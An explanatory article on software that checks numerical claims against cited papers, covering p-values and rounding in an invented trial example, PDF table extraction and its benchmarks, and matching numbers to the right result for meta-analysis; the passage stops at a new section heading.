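# Automated checking of numerical claims against the papers they cite

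## The questions one can ask of a reported number

Automated checking of numerical claims uses software to test the numbers in scientific writing. A numerical claim is a statement whose truth depends on a quantity in it, such as "the drug cut relapses by 30%". Writers usually cite a paper as the source for such a claim. Some programs find that paper, extract the relevant figures from its tables and decide whether they support the claim. Others check a single paper by recomputing its statistics from other figures it reports. Peer reviewers have long done both jobs by hand when they had time. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, a report on a competition between checking programs, point out that the work gets harder as the number of submissions grows. Language models add to the work, since they now write many of the sentences that need checking.

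"Is this number right?" can mean several things, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. A language model, asked to summarise the research on some illness, writes that a drug "significantly cut relapses by 30%" and cites a trial. The trial, also invented, has a table with this row:

| Outcome | Drug | No treatment | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | 21 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 0.048 |

A hurried reader would accept the sentence because the groups are the same size, 21 is 30% less than 30, and 0.048 is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

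### Six questions

| Question | Notion | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program read the table correctly? | Faithful extraction | The table with its row labels, column headers, caption and notes |
| Is this the right result? | Result identity | The study, group, outcome, time point, measure and unit that the claim is about |
| Does the result make the sentence true? | Support | The claim and the right cells |
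| Do the paper's numbers agree with one another? | Consistency | The paper's own statistics |
| Could any data set yield them? | Possibility | The number, the sample size and the kind of data |
| Did they come from the work described? | Provenance | The study's files, code and logs |

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. A program can copy the row 21, 60, 30, 60, 0.048 correctly and still have the wrong row. Trials lose patients, and investigators must either leave those patients out of an analysis or estimate their outcomes. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, many trials lack outcomes for more than 10% of the patients they randomised. One paper may therefore report two relapse rates for the same drug, one for everyone who entered the trial and one for those who finished treatment, and a program can check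 a claim against the wrong one.

Suppose the model uses the right row but writes "cut relapses by 30 percentage points". That sentence is false, because the share of patients who relapsed fell from 50% to 35%, a drop of 15 percentage points.

The sentence the model actually wrote is better supported. The counts give 30% and the printed p-value is under 0.05, so the row appears to confirm it. But the usual two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.097. If the paper's methods section states that all tests were two-sided, the paper contradicts itself, and the model's sentence repeats one of the conflicting claims.

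A paper's numbers can agree with each other and still be impossible. Suppose the paper also reports a mean of 0.51 relapses per patient among 60 untreated patients, with the same mean in the table and the text, and statistics that follow from it. The total number of relapses must be a whole number. Thirty relapses would give a mean of 0.50 and 31 would give 0.52 after rounding, so the mean cannot be 0.51. The GRIM test checks reported means for this kind of error.

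An arithmetically possible number may also come from the wrong place. If a trial's statistician took 21 in 60 from an interim data file by mistake, arithmetic would not reveal the error. Reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, measure or run is called misattribution. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers that AI research agents had written, together with the files behind them. One paper gave 1.57 as the multiplier for the extra operations that a quantum circuit needed, but in the agent's files 1.57 was the number of seconds that one step took to run.

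A yes to the last question in the table doesn't guarantee a yes to the questions above it either. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a check that reruns the calculation behind each number an AI agent types into a paper, which makes it strong on provenance. One agent wrote that there were 14 data series, and the number passed because the rerun also gave 14. But two of the 14 were variants of other series, and the sentence was about distinct series, of which there were 12.

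Software of this kind does not address a seventh question, whether the drug works, so numbers from a badly run trial can pass all six checks.

### The statistics in the example

The risk of relapse is 21/60 = 35% with the drug and 30/60 = 50% without it. The absolute change is 15 percentage points. The relative change is that difference divided by the risk without the drug, 15/50 = 30%. Trial reports often give it as a risk ratio, here 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. A drug that took the risk from 0.50% to 0.35% would also cut relapses by 30%, but it would prevent relapse in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 150 for the drug in this example.

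Reporting guidelines ask for both relative and absolute effects. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials comply, so a checker often has to work out the missing figure. Simple arithmetic may not give the same result as the trial's own analysis. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes a comparison of two kinds of stomach-acid drug in which 2,459 of 13,415 patients died in hospital in one group and 2,333 of 13,356 in the other. The trial's authors reported a risk ratio of 1.05 and an absolute difference of 0.93 percentage points. Dividing the raw risks gives 1.05, but subtracting them gives 0.86. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that the investigators assigned treatments to clusters of patients and used a statistical model that allows for this. A program that simply subtracts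 would report an error where there probably is none.

The word "significantly" rests on the p-value, and the p-value rests on a test statistic: a number that summarises how far the data lie from what one would expect under a null hypothesis, here that the drug makes no difference. If both groups shared the overall risk of 51/120 = 0.425, the difference between two groups of 60 would vary by chance with a standard error of

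√(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.0903.

The observed difference of 0.15 is 1.66 times as large, so the test statistic is z = 1.66.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would have been at least as large as it was if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. That probability depends on whether the test counts differences in one direction or both. A two-sided test counts differences at least this large in either direction and gives 0.097. A one-sided test counts only those that favour the drug and gives half that, 0.048. The 0.048 in the invented table is therefore an unlabelled one-sided p-value.

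Greenland and colleagues consider one-sided tests appropriate when the question has one side, for instance whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. Because two-sided tests are the default, they want authors to note when they use a one-sided test. The p-value also depends on the formula. A continuity correction, which some statistical software applies by default to a table of this shape, raises the two-sided value from 0.097 to 0.14. So 21 against 30 has no single p-value, and a checker needs to know which test the authors ran before it can check the one they reported.

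A p-value for a drug trial is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, so a p-value of 0.048 does not mean there is a 4.8% chance that the drug has no effect. This mistake is common even among people trained in statistics. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

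A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that would yield a two-sided p-value above 0.05 if each were the hypothesis being tested. For the change in relapse risk, it runs from approximately a fall of 32.5 points to a rise of 2.5 points. The interval includes zero change, as expected with a two-sided p-value of 0.097. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

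### What a printed number stands for

Authors round, and a checker has to allow for it. A value v printed with d decimals stands for any exact value from

v − 0.5 × 10^−d to v + 0.5 × 10^−d.

A printed 15.1 stands for any value from 15.05 to 15.15, a range called the rounding interval. Nguyen and Bagci's collection of slips by AI agents includes a 15.1 where the data gave 15.04, just outside the interval. Whether the end points belong to the interval depends on how the author's software rounds an exact half. A program that compares decimals must also allow for tiny errors in computer arithmetic, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues widen the interval by one part in a billion.

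When a check recomputes a result from a rounded number, it has to use the full range of values the number could stand for. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), which used a program called statcheck to recompute published p-values, gives the example of a reported t = 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, which looks like an error. But 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, and the p-values for that range run from .0613 down to .0498. The actual t may have been 2.049, in which case the reported p < .05 is correct.

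The final zero in "2.0" shows that the value was rounded to one decimal place. If it were printed as "2", the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 and the p-value anywhere from over 0.14 to under 0.02, so hardly any reported p-value near the threshold could count as wrong. A program has to keep the printed string, because storing 2.0 as the number 2 loses this precision.

Rounding also adds uncertainty to calculations that look exact. If the trial paper had given only "35%" and "50%", the relative reduction could lie between 1 − 35.5/49.5 = 28.3% and 1 − 34.5/50.5 = 31.7%. A sentence that gives "28%" or "32%" might then be correct if its writer had the counts.

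### From sentence to verdict

A program checks a cited number in six steps: claim, source, extraction, matching, computation and verdict. In the invented example, it picks out the sentence and its parts (a drug, relapses, a fall of 30%, "significantly"), follows the citation to the trial, and turns the trial's tables into data. It then matches the claim to the relapse row and to the columns for the drug and for no treatment, computes 1 − (21/60)/(30/60) = 0.30, and compares the p-value with 0.05. Finally, it issues a verdict. Fact-checking systems commonly use three verdicts, which *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) lists as supported, refuted and not enough evidence.

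Real systems skip or merge steps. Böschen (2026), in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser*, presents a program that doesn't start from a claim or citation. It turns a document's tables into grids with captions and footnotes attached, extracts the test results, recomputes p-values where it can and optionally compares them with the printed ones. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe Skepthical, an automatic reviewer that covers more of the steps. One language model lists the paper's most important cited statements, at most ten on the first pass. Others trace each citation to an entry in the reference list and then to a paper on the arXiv preprint server, which the system downloads. A further model receives the statement and the whole cited paper and returns one of five verdicts, which include "supported", "contradicted" and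 "unrelated". That model does the extraction, matching and computation in a single reading, so nobody can inspect them separately. Several teams in the competition that Ho and colleagues ran instead turned the table or figure into text before judging the claim. Separate steps make it possible to see where a verdict went wrong, but each step can also introduce errors. If six steps each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of one another, all six would succeed 74% of the time.

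The chain joins two older lines of work. In language processing, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and justifying it, and researchers in that field built the datasets that pair claims with tables. In psychology and medicine, researchers looked for errors inside published papers. For *Willingness to Share Research Data*, Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues used a spreadsheet to recompute the p-values of 49 psychology articles, and statcheck later recomputed those of tens of thousands of articles. Skepthical does both kinds of work, since a separate part of it extracts a paper's own numbers and tests them with fixed Python functions.

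### Counting a checker's mistakes

Precision is the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran a program that certifies a claim when it can trace the number to the right result in the agent's files, then had people label a sample of the claims without seeing its verdicts. Of the 211 sampled claims that reported a result, the program had certified 85, and the labels agreed for 78 of them, a precision of 92%. People found 158 of the 211 claims traceable, so recall was 78/158, or 49%. Recall would be lower in an ordinary paper, about 35%, because the sample overrepresented easily certified claims.

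In that study, a positive verdict means that the number is good. In most error-hunting programs it means that the number is bad, so precision and recall measure something different. Nguyen and Bagci tested their check on numbers that AI agents had added to papers. Two language models audited these numbers and labeled 13 as errors and 193 as correct. The check flagged 12 of the 13 errors, a recall of 92%. It also raised false alarms on 24 of the 193 correct numbers, or 12%. Because errors were rare, only 12 of the 36 flagged numbers were errors, a precision of 33%. People then recomputed the flagged numbers by hand and found that two of the supposed false alarms were real errors that both models had missed.

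These counts suggest that natural errors are scarce and hard to label, so many researchers use seeded errors, which they put into papers on purpose. Zubeldia and colleagues seeded 357 errors in 30 recent preprints. They also gave each reviewing system an untouched copy of every paper it reviewed, because false alarms are easiest to see in papers without seeded errors.

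## Reading a table out of a paper without changing it

Suppose a program misreads the 21 in the relapse row of the invented trial as 27. The risk with the drug becomes 27/60 = 45% instead of 35%, and the relative reduction becomes 1 − 45/50 = 10%. Even if the checker's matching and arithmetic are perfect, it will now reject the correct figure of 30% and accept a sentence that gives 10%.

Most papers reach a checker as PDF files, which store instructions for drawing each character in a given font at a given position. The file usually doesn't mark where a row starts or which column a header belongs to. A row of relapse figures, for example, is stored as a few short strings at the same height. A program has to infer the table from the spacing and ruled lines, as a human reader does.

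### From characters to cells

In *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents*, Soric, Manolescu and colleagues (2025) divide table extraction into two steps. Table detection finds the rectangle on the page that holds a table. Structure recognition then identifies the rows, the columns and the cells that span several rows or columns. They include reading the characters in the second step because a program can't assign a character to a cell until it knows where the cells are.

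Errors in the first step carry over into the second. Soric and colleagues count a table as found if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles is more than half of the total area they cover together. A table can therefore count as found even if the program cut off its last row.

Headers cause much of the trouble in the second step. Suppose the trial's full table gives relapses at six and at twelve months, with each time point printed once above a pair of columns, "Drug" and "No treatment". In HTML, the cell for "6 months" has an attribute that makes it span two columns. If a program drops that attribute, "12 months" shifts left, above the untreated patients' six-month figures. The numbers are still correct, but some are labeled with the wrong time. Choosing the right time point for a claim is a separate problem, and no program can solve it once the headers are misplaced.

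A program reading a table can also get the characters wrong. For example, it can merge a superscript footnote mark with the number before it, so that 21 with note 2 becomes 212. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026) sorts the failures of table-reading programs into nine types, in two groups. Structural errors change the grid or put content in the wrong cell, as when a header shifts to the wrong column. Textual errors, such as the merged footnote mark, change what is inside a cell but leave the grid essentially right.

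### Four routes to the same table

The safest way to read a table is from the paper's source files rather than its PDF. Many arXiv papers include their LaTeX source, in which ampersands separate cells and a command gives the number of columns a header covers. Publishers also supply PubMed Central with XML versions of many biomedical articles. Both formats mark up tables explicitly, so a program only has to convert them. Conversion can still go wrong because authors define their own LaTeX commands, and many papers have neither LaTeX nor XML available. Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta (2026) retrieved 4,000 materials science articles from PubMed Central for *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID*, and only 2,595 had both a valid PDF and matching XML.

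Popular rule-based tools such as Camelot, PyMuPDF and PDFPlumber take the characters and positions stored in the PDF, known as its text layer, and look for ruled lines and words that line up. They need little computing power and copy digits directly instead of recognising them from an image, but they do badly on tables with few ruled lines. GROBID, a program that turns scientific PDFs into structured text, also starts from the text layer but uses trained models to label each piece of text as paragraph, heading, table and so on. It matters more than its table scores suggest because several large open collections of papers contain text it extracted, and a checker that relies on one of them inherits any changes GROBID made to the tables.

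Specialised recognition models work from an image of the page. Table Transformer uses one model to find the table and a second to find its rows and columns, then fills the cells with characters from the text layer. Docling, an open-source library, also finds the table first and then its rows and columns, but in the set-up that Soric and colleagues tested, it recognised the characters from the image. MonkeyOCR uses a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) trained on documents to generate the cell contents.

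The fourth route is to show the page to a general vision-language model and ask for the table as HTML. The model generates every character anew, so it can produce a plausible number that isn't on the page. Foppiano and colleagues raise this concern about image-based reading in general, particularly for technical content such as gene names and chemical formulas.

When checking numbers, it matters whether the digits come from the text layer or from a picture. The text layer can be unreliable too. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), a study of AI agents that digitise clinical trial protocols, includes instructions for files whose characters decode to junk. The agent may still use the characters' stored positions to find the table's grid, but it has to read the contents from an image of the page. If the page has no table, the agent must report that and not invent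 one.

Soric and colleagues ran 15 methods on 86,000 pages. The selected results below show how much performance depends on the kind of document. Each score combines precision and recall for finding tables, with each table found weighted by how closely the copy matches the original. A perfect score is 1.

| Route | Tool | Biomedical articles | arXiv papers | Geological reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
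| Rules on the text layer | Camelot | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Rules on the text layer | PyMuPDF | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Trained labelling of the text layer | GROBID | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Specialised recognition | Docling | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Specialised recognition | MonkeyOCR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| General vision-language model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The rule-based tools do well only on the geological reports, which are mostly Word documents whose tables have borders. GROBID, trained on scientific articles, does worst on these. The specialised models do well on all three, though they too do somewhat worse on arXiv papers.

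Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.74 on the biomedical set to 0.35 on the arXiv set. One cause is that the general models produced a table for almost every page, whether or not it contained one. Every biomedical page contains a table, but only 5,214 of the 36,869 arXiv pages do. Most earlier benchmarks had no pages without tables, so they couldn't have revealed this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model and its successors are much better, but reading pages more accurately won't fix this problem on its own.

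Confidence scores don't reliably filter out such invented tables. When Table Transformer marked regions of arXiv pages as tables with 80% to 90% confidence, fewer than 2% of those regions were tables. But its confidence matched its accuracy well on biomedical articles like those in its training data.

Foppiano and colleagues combined two of the routes by adding a small image model that marks where the tables are and leaving GROBID to read the text inside the marked areas. On the geological reports, the score for finding tables rose from 0.16 to 0.94. Extracting the contents of the cells remained the weak point, probably because GROBID's table model had learned from only 75 examples in 22 documents.

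### What a faithful copy keeps

An extraction is faithful if it contains every cell of the printed table and no others, each with its printed value and attached to its own row labels and column headers, along with the caption and notes. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, a benchmark for programs that read documents, give the core of this a compact form. They write each data cell as a triple:

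(row labels, column headers, value)

In the table with two time points, one triple would be (Relapse, 12 months / Drug, 21 of 60). Two tables have the same content if they produce the same collection of triples. Layout doesn't affect the comparison, so a copy can show "12 months" once above two columns or repeat it in each.

In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) compare 21 programs that extract tables from PDFs. They state a similar standard, asking whether a reader who has only the copy could reconstruct all the content and every link between a cell and its headers.

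A checker needs slightly more than either standard requires. It needs the captions and notes, because they often include the unit or the fact that a p-value is one-sided. It also needs each number as printed. In one of Horn and Keuper's examples, the output turns 85.0% into 85%, which they count as harmless. For most readers it is, but it makes the rounding interval ten times wider.

### TEDS and GriTS

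Researchers usually score a copied table with one of two measures. TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity, treats the table as a tree: the table is the root, its rows are branches and its cells are leaves. It counts the changes needed to turn the copy into the original:

TEDS = 1 − d(T_copy, T_true) / max(|T_copy|, |T_true|)

Here |T| is the number of nodes in a tree and d is the total weight of the changes. Adding, deleting or relabelling a node counts as 1, and correcting the text of a cell counts as the share of its characters that have to change.

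GriTS, for grid table similarity, compares the two tables as grids. It deletes rows and columns until it has the two most similar sub-grids of equal shape, then computes

GriTS = 2 × Σ f(copy cell, true cell) / (number of cells in copy + number of cells in original)

The sum runs over the matched cells, and f lies between 0 and 1. One version, GriTS-Top, sets f by comparing the rows and columns that each cell covers. Another, GriTS-Con, compares the cells' text by the longest sequence of characters they share.

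The misread relapse row shows the problem with both. Changing "21 of 60" to "27 of 60" turns a 30% reduction into a 10% one, but it alters only one character in eight, so d = 0.125. The small table has 8 cells in 2 rows, which makes 11 nodes with the root, so TEDS = 1 − 0.125/11 = 0.989. GriTS-Con is 0.984, and GriTS-Top is 1.

The problem is worse in larger tables. A table with 20 rows and 6 columns has 141 nodes. If a program reads 1.12 as 112, it drops one character in four, so TEDS is 1 − 0.25/141 = 0.998. Reading −2.8 as 2.8 gives the same score, although it turns a fall into a rise. If the program instead reads every number correctly but inserts one blank row, it adds 7 nodes, and TEDS drops to 1 − 7/148 = 0.953. The blank row changes no values, but it lowers the score about 27 times as much as the lost decimal point.

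A TEDS or GriTS score is high when most of the table is right, which is reasonable for someone who wants searchable text. But a checker usually needs two or four particular cells, and a high score gives little assurance that the numbers in those cells are correct.

### Horn and Keuper's comparison

Horn and Keuper wanted to find out how far these scores depart from human judgement, and then to rank current programs by a better measure. They started from the 38,010 papers posted on arXiv in December 2025, kept those with licences that allow reuse, and extracted 41,090 tables whose LaTeX source compiled on its own. They placed 451 of these tables among filler text on 100 artificial pages with randomly varied fonts, margins and columns. From the LaTeX source, they knew exactly what each table should contain, and the papers were too recent for any of the 21 programs to have seen the tables in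 training.

Three people each rated the same 518 copies against their originals on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged each copy on one broad criterion, whether it preserved all values, headers and the links between them. The raters agreed fairly well, with any two differing by 1.2 points on average.

Horn and Keuper then measured the correlation between each automatic score and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. TEDS reached 0.68 and GriTS-Con 0.70. They also gave eight language models the original and the copy, and asked them to list the main errors and then award 0 to 10 points. The weakest model reached 0.76. Gemma-4-31b-it, a model with freely available weights, reached 0.93 at 18 cents per thousand tables, and they used it to score the programs. The advantage didn't depend much on the prompt, since a one-line request to rate the match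 also beat TEDS and GriTS with every model.

A selection of the results, with TEDS for comparison:

| Program | Kind | Model judge (0–10) | Simple tables | Complex tables | TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 9.55 | 9.58 | 9.49 | 0.85 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Small specialised model | 9.08 | 9.41 | 8.91 | 0.83 |
| Mathpix | Commercial service | 8.53 | 9.32 | 7.77 | 0.74 |
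| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 7.02 | 6.94 | 7.01 | 0.63 |
| MinerU2.5 | Specialised model | 6.49 | 7.07 | 6.35 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 nano | General model | 6.48 | 7.63 | 5.47 | 0.32 |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | Rules on the text layer | 5.25 | 6.78 | 3.91 | n/a |
| GROBID | Trained labelling of the text layer | 2.10 | 2.27 | 2.09 | n/a |

MinerU2.5 and GPT-5 nano have practically the same judged quality, yet their TEDS scores differ by 0.46. The last two programs have no TEDS score because their output had no table structure. LightOnOCR came close to the best models with only one billion parameters, so size isn't decisive. Some programs lost more than two points on complex headers.

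General vision-language models took the top two places in Horn and Keuper's test, though they had done poorly on most of Soric and colleagues' documents. This is partly because the models were newer, but the tests also differ. All of Horn and Keuper's pages contain tables, and their procedure only looks for a copy of each true table in the output, so a program isn't penalized for inventing an extra one.

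The ranking also uses only artificial pages with tables from arXiv, and it includes no scans or medical records. Horn and Keuper removed the captions before building the pages, so the scores don't measure whether a program keeps a caption attached to its table. They note that the best programs still altered values and attached headers to the wrong cells.

The figure of 0.93 also needs some care. To help the raters spot small differences, Horn and Keuper showed them a list of candidate errors written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have pulled the human ratings towards those of language models. Claude scored 0.94 as a judge, but two models that did not help write the list came within 0.02 of it, so the effect is probably small. The best judges also agreed with one another (0.93 to 0.95) more than the human raters did (0.81 to 0.91), which Horn and Keuper read as a sign of shared bias. The sample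 also ranged from ruined copies to perfect ones. A judge can sort those well and still miss a single wrong digit in an otherwise perfect table, which is the case that matters most here.

Results also depend on whether the table has already been cropped from the page. In *CLEAR* (2026), a version of MinerU failed on only one of 30 tables from a public set of single-table images. A small general model, Qwen3.5-4B, kept merging or splitting cells, and raising its output limit didn't fix this.

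### ParseBench-2

Doulcet and colleagues built *ParseBench-2*, published in November 2026, around the complaint that a wrong digit barely changes a score. In their example, a table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers still scored 98.7 out of 100 on the table measure of ParseBench-1, their earlier benchmark. That measure averages GriTS with a row-by-row comparison. The researchers work at LlamaIndex, which sells a document-reading program called LlamaParse.

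The scoring method starts from a list of errors and the points a table should lose for each. Critical errors are those that can mislead a reader, such as a lost minus sign, a misplaced decimal point, a wrong digit or two swapped column headers. One critical error must take at least 10 points off an otherwise correct table. A missing value, which leaves a visible gap, must take off at least 5, and harmless changes such as different HTML markup must take off nothing. The final score is either the share of content that the program recovered or a ceiling that falls with every error, whichever is lower. The first critical error lowers the ceiling from 100 to 90. In a table of N cells, where N is more than 80, each further critical error lowers it by 10 × 80/N points. Ten wrong numbers scattered over a table of 459 cells would bring the ceiling to about 74.

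The team acknowledges that the severity levels are its own judgement. It also tuned its measure on the same kinds of test cases that it used to compare the measure with older ones, which explains part of the measure's lead.

On tables, LlamaParse's most expensive setting scored 94.6, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 and Gemini 4 scored 92.8. The company that makes LlamaParse also made the benchmark, so it has an interest in the result, and a half-point lead proves very little. The typical general model did better on tables than the typical dedicated program, and this finding is easier to trust because it runs against the company's interest. The test documents are mostly from business and government, such as financial statements and insurance filings, so the scores may not carry over to scientific papers.

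Even an average score of 94.6 is hard to translate into a risk for a checker. Any page with a critical error scores at most 90, so the average could come from a few pages with very low scores among many perfect ones, or from one misleading number on roughly half of all pages.

Doulcet and colleagues also tested a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as a judge, showing it the page and two copies and asking it to choose the better copy. It usually preferred a correct copy to a faulty one, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons. The test was small, with one page per type of error. Horn and Keuper gave their judges the true table in LaTeX, but a checker in use has no true table, so the test with only the page is closer to actual use.

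### Missed tables and corrupted tables

Models with similar average scores can fail in different ways, which matters to a checker. In Horn and Keuper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.02 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.85. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often left out a table completely but copied most of the others almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned many tables with some damage, with scores spread around 5 to 8.

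Horn and Keuper suggest that for some uses a missed table is better than a corrupted one, and checking claims is one of them. If the trial's table is missing, the checker should return "not enough evidence", and a person can then open the paper. If the table has 27 in place of 21, the checker confidently returns "refuted", and nobody has a reason to look at the paper. Doulcet and colleagues instead put a missing table at the top of their list of table errors, above a wrong digit, which makes sense for a company that feeds documents into a database.

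A program that misses a table may compare a claim with the wrong one unless it detects the omission. For example, if a paper gives relapse rates for all patients in one table and for those who finished treatment in another, a program that extracts only the second may use it to check a claim about all patients. Checking that the number of extracted tables matches the number of captions beginning with "Table" would catch many such cases with little computation.

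One way to detect a corrupted table is to extract it twice by methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way, such as from the text layer and from an image, and to send any disagreement to a person. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used a similar check on Ukrainian legal exam questions, which came as ruled tables in PDFs. A standard table parser extracted the questions, and a second program that shared no code with it rebuilt the rows and columns from the ruled lines. The comparison ignored differences in spacing because the two programs joined broken lines differently, so it missed a fault in the first program, which had run words together in 489 of about 12,000 questions. Similarly, a comparison of numbers that treats 2.0 and 2 as equal will miss a lost zero.

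Comparing the numbers in a table can also reveal a misreading. The invented trial reports a one-sided p-value of 0.048 beside its counts, but the same test on the misread counts, 27 relapses against 30, would give about 0.29. A program that checks papers for mistakes by recomputing p-values would report this mismatch as the authors' error, and they would be blamed for the software's misreading unless someone checked the page.

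## Knowing which result a number belongs to

A program can copy every cell of a table correctly and still check a claim against the wrong one. Suppose the relapse table in the invented trial has a second row, for the patients who completed treatment:

| Patients counted | Drug | No treatment | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the trial | 21 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 30% |
| Those who completed treatment | 18 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 28% |

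A checker that uses the second row will reject the sentence "cut relapses by 30%", although the trial supports that figure. Whether "significantly" is correct also depends on the row, because the one-sided p-value is 0.048 for the first row and 0.079 for the second. A program can also mix the rows. If it pairs the 18 relapses from the second row with the 60 patients from the first, it will calculate a 30% risk with the drug and a reduction of 40%, a figure that appears nowhere in the trial.

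### What identifies a result

A number's result identity is what it is a result of: the study, group, outcome, time point, measure and unit. Two numbers describe the same result only if all of these match. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, put most of this into a formula. Their program, also called MetaRigor, extracts results for meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. It labels each result with its study and a target:

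target = (comparison, population, outcome, time point, analysis conditions)

The two rows in the invented table differ only in the population. A checker also needs the measure and the unit, because a claim may give a percentage, a ratio or a count.

Xie and colleagues found a mismatch in data extracted from SELECT2, a trial of surgical clot removal after large strokes. The data to extract were deaths within 90 days, which were 68 of 177 patients with the procedure and 71 of 171 without it. OpenHands, a general-purpose AI agent that they tested for comparison, correctly copied the trial's deaths in hospital instead, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. The risk ratio is 0.93 in both cases, so a checker that looked only at the relative effect would miss the error. But 38% of the treated patients had died by 90 days, compared with 24% in hospital.

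Claims often leave out details needed to identify the result. "Cut relapses by 30%" doesn't specify the time point or which patients the writer counted. A checker needs a rule for filling these gaps, such as assuming that a claim refers to everyone who entered the trial unless it specifies otherwise. Without such a rule, the most useful output is both candidate rows from the results table, with a note that the claim fits only one.

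A number may also come from a different report of the same study. A citation leads to one paper, but a trial may have several papers, supplements and a registry entry. Xie and colleagues point out that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for medical reviews, tells reviewers to link these reports and treat the study, rather than each report, as the unit of interest. A checker that reads only the cited paper may find only six-month results when the claim is about a later follow-up.

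### Turning a paper into records

Most of the evidence on automatic extraction comes from meta-analysis, where researchers have always had to store each result's numbers together with the facts that identify it. For a yes/no outcome such as relapse, they need the number of events and the number of patients in each group, four numbers in all. For a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, they need each group's mean, standard deviation and size, which makes six. From these a program can calculate the effect and its uncertainty. The standard error of a difference between two means, for example, is

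√(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

where SD is a group's standard deviation and n its size.

Some papers print the standard deviation, and others print the standard error of each mean, SD/√n. In a trial with groups of 60, mistaking the standard error for the standard deviation makes the spread look 7.7 times smaller than it is. A meta-analysis that weights studies by the inverse of their variance would then give the trial 60 times its proper weight.

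Developers can guard against such mistakes with a schema, a fixed list of fields that the language model has to fill. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) describes a system that links trial registries with published papers. Its schema has a field for the type of spread and another for the unit of analysis, in case a trial analysed eyes or lesions instead of patients, since a trial with 60 patients can report on 120 eyes.

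The instructions that accompany the schema affect which result the model picks. *AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that draws forest plots, the standard chart of a meta-analysis. The program's prompt contains the paper, the comparison and the outcome. The model must decide whether the outcome is binary or continuous, explain its reasoning and then fill in the four or six fields. If the paper reports several time points, the model must use the one closest to the time of interest, or else the latest. The prompt has no rule for choosing between populations, so either row of the invented table would satisfy it.

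After extraction, a program can run simple checks, such as whether a group has more events than patients. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, add range and consistency checks to a ten-stage pipeline and send flagged items to a person. They expect errors such as reading the wrong table or confusing everyone randomised with those who followed the treatment plan. Range checks won't find these errors, since a wrong figure such as 18 events in 50 patients can still be plausible. The model also rates its confidence in each field, but Lin and Yeh haven't tested whether fields with high ratings are more often correct.

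MetaRigor separates finding results from choosing among them. A model first lists the paper's results, each with its group, outcome, time point and population. It then compares each one with the target and returns "match", "mismatch" or "unresolved", with reasons. Its instructions forbid combining time points or populations, using numbers from memory, or working backwards from a review's conclusions. The model must give a source location for every number, and ordinary code retrieves the text there. If any number in a result lacks a valid location, the program discards the whole result.

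This source check removes some errors but leaves most of them. In Xie and colleagues' test, MetaRigor produced 209 complete results, of which 174 were right. The check discarded ten, and the published percentages imply that six of those were wrong and four were right. The other 29 wrong results had valid source locations for every number. A quoted passage helps a reader see where a number came from and exposes numbers that a model made up. But the in-hospital deaths from SELECT2 would pass the check, because they are in the paper.

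### From single items to linked records

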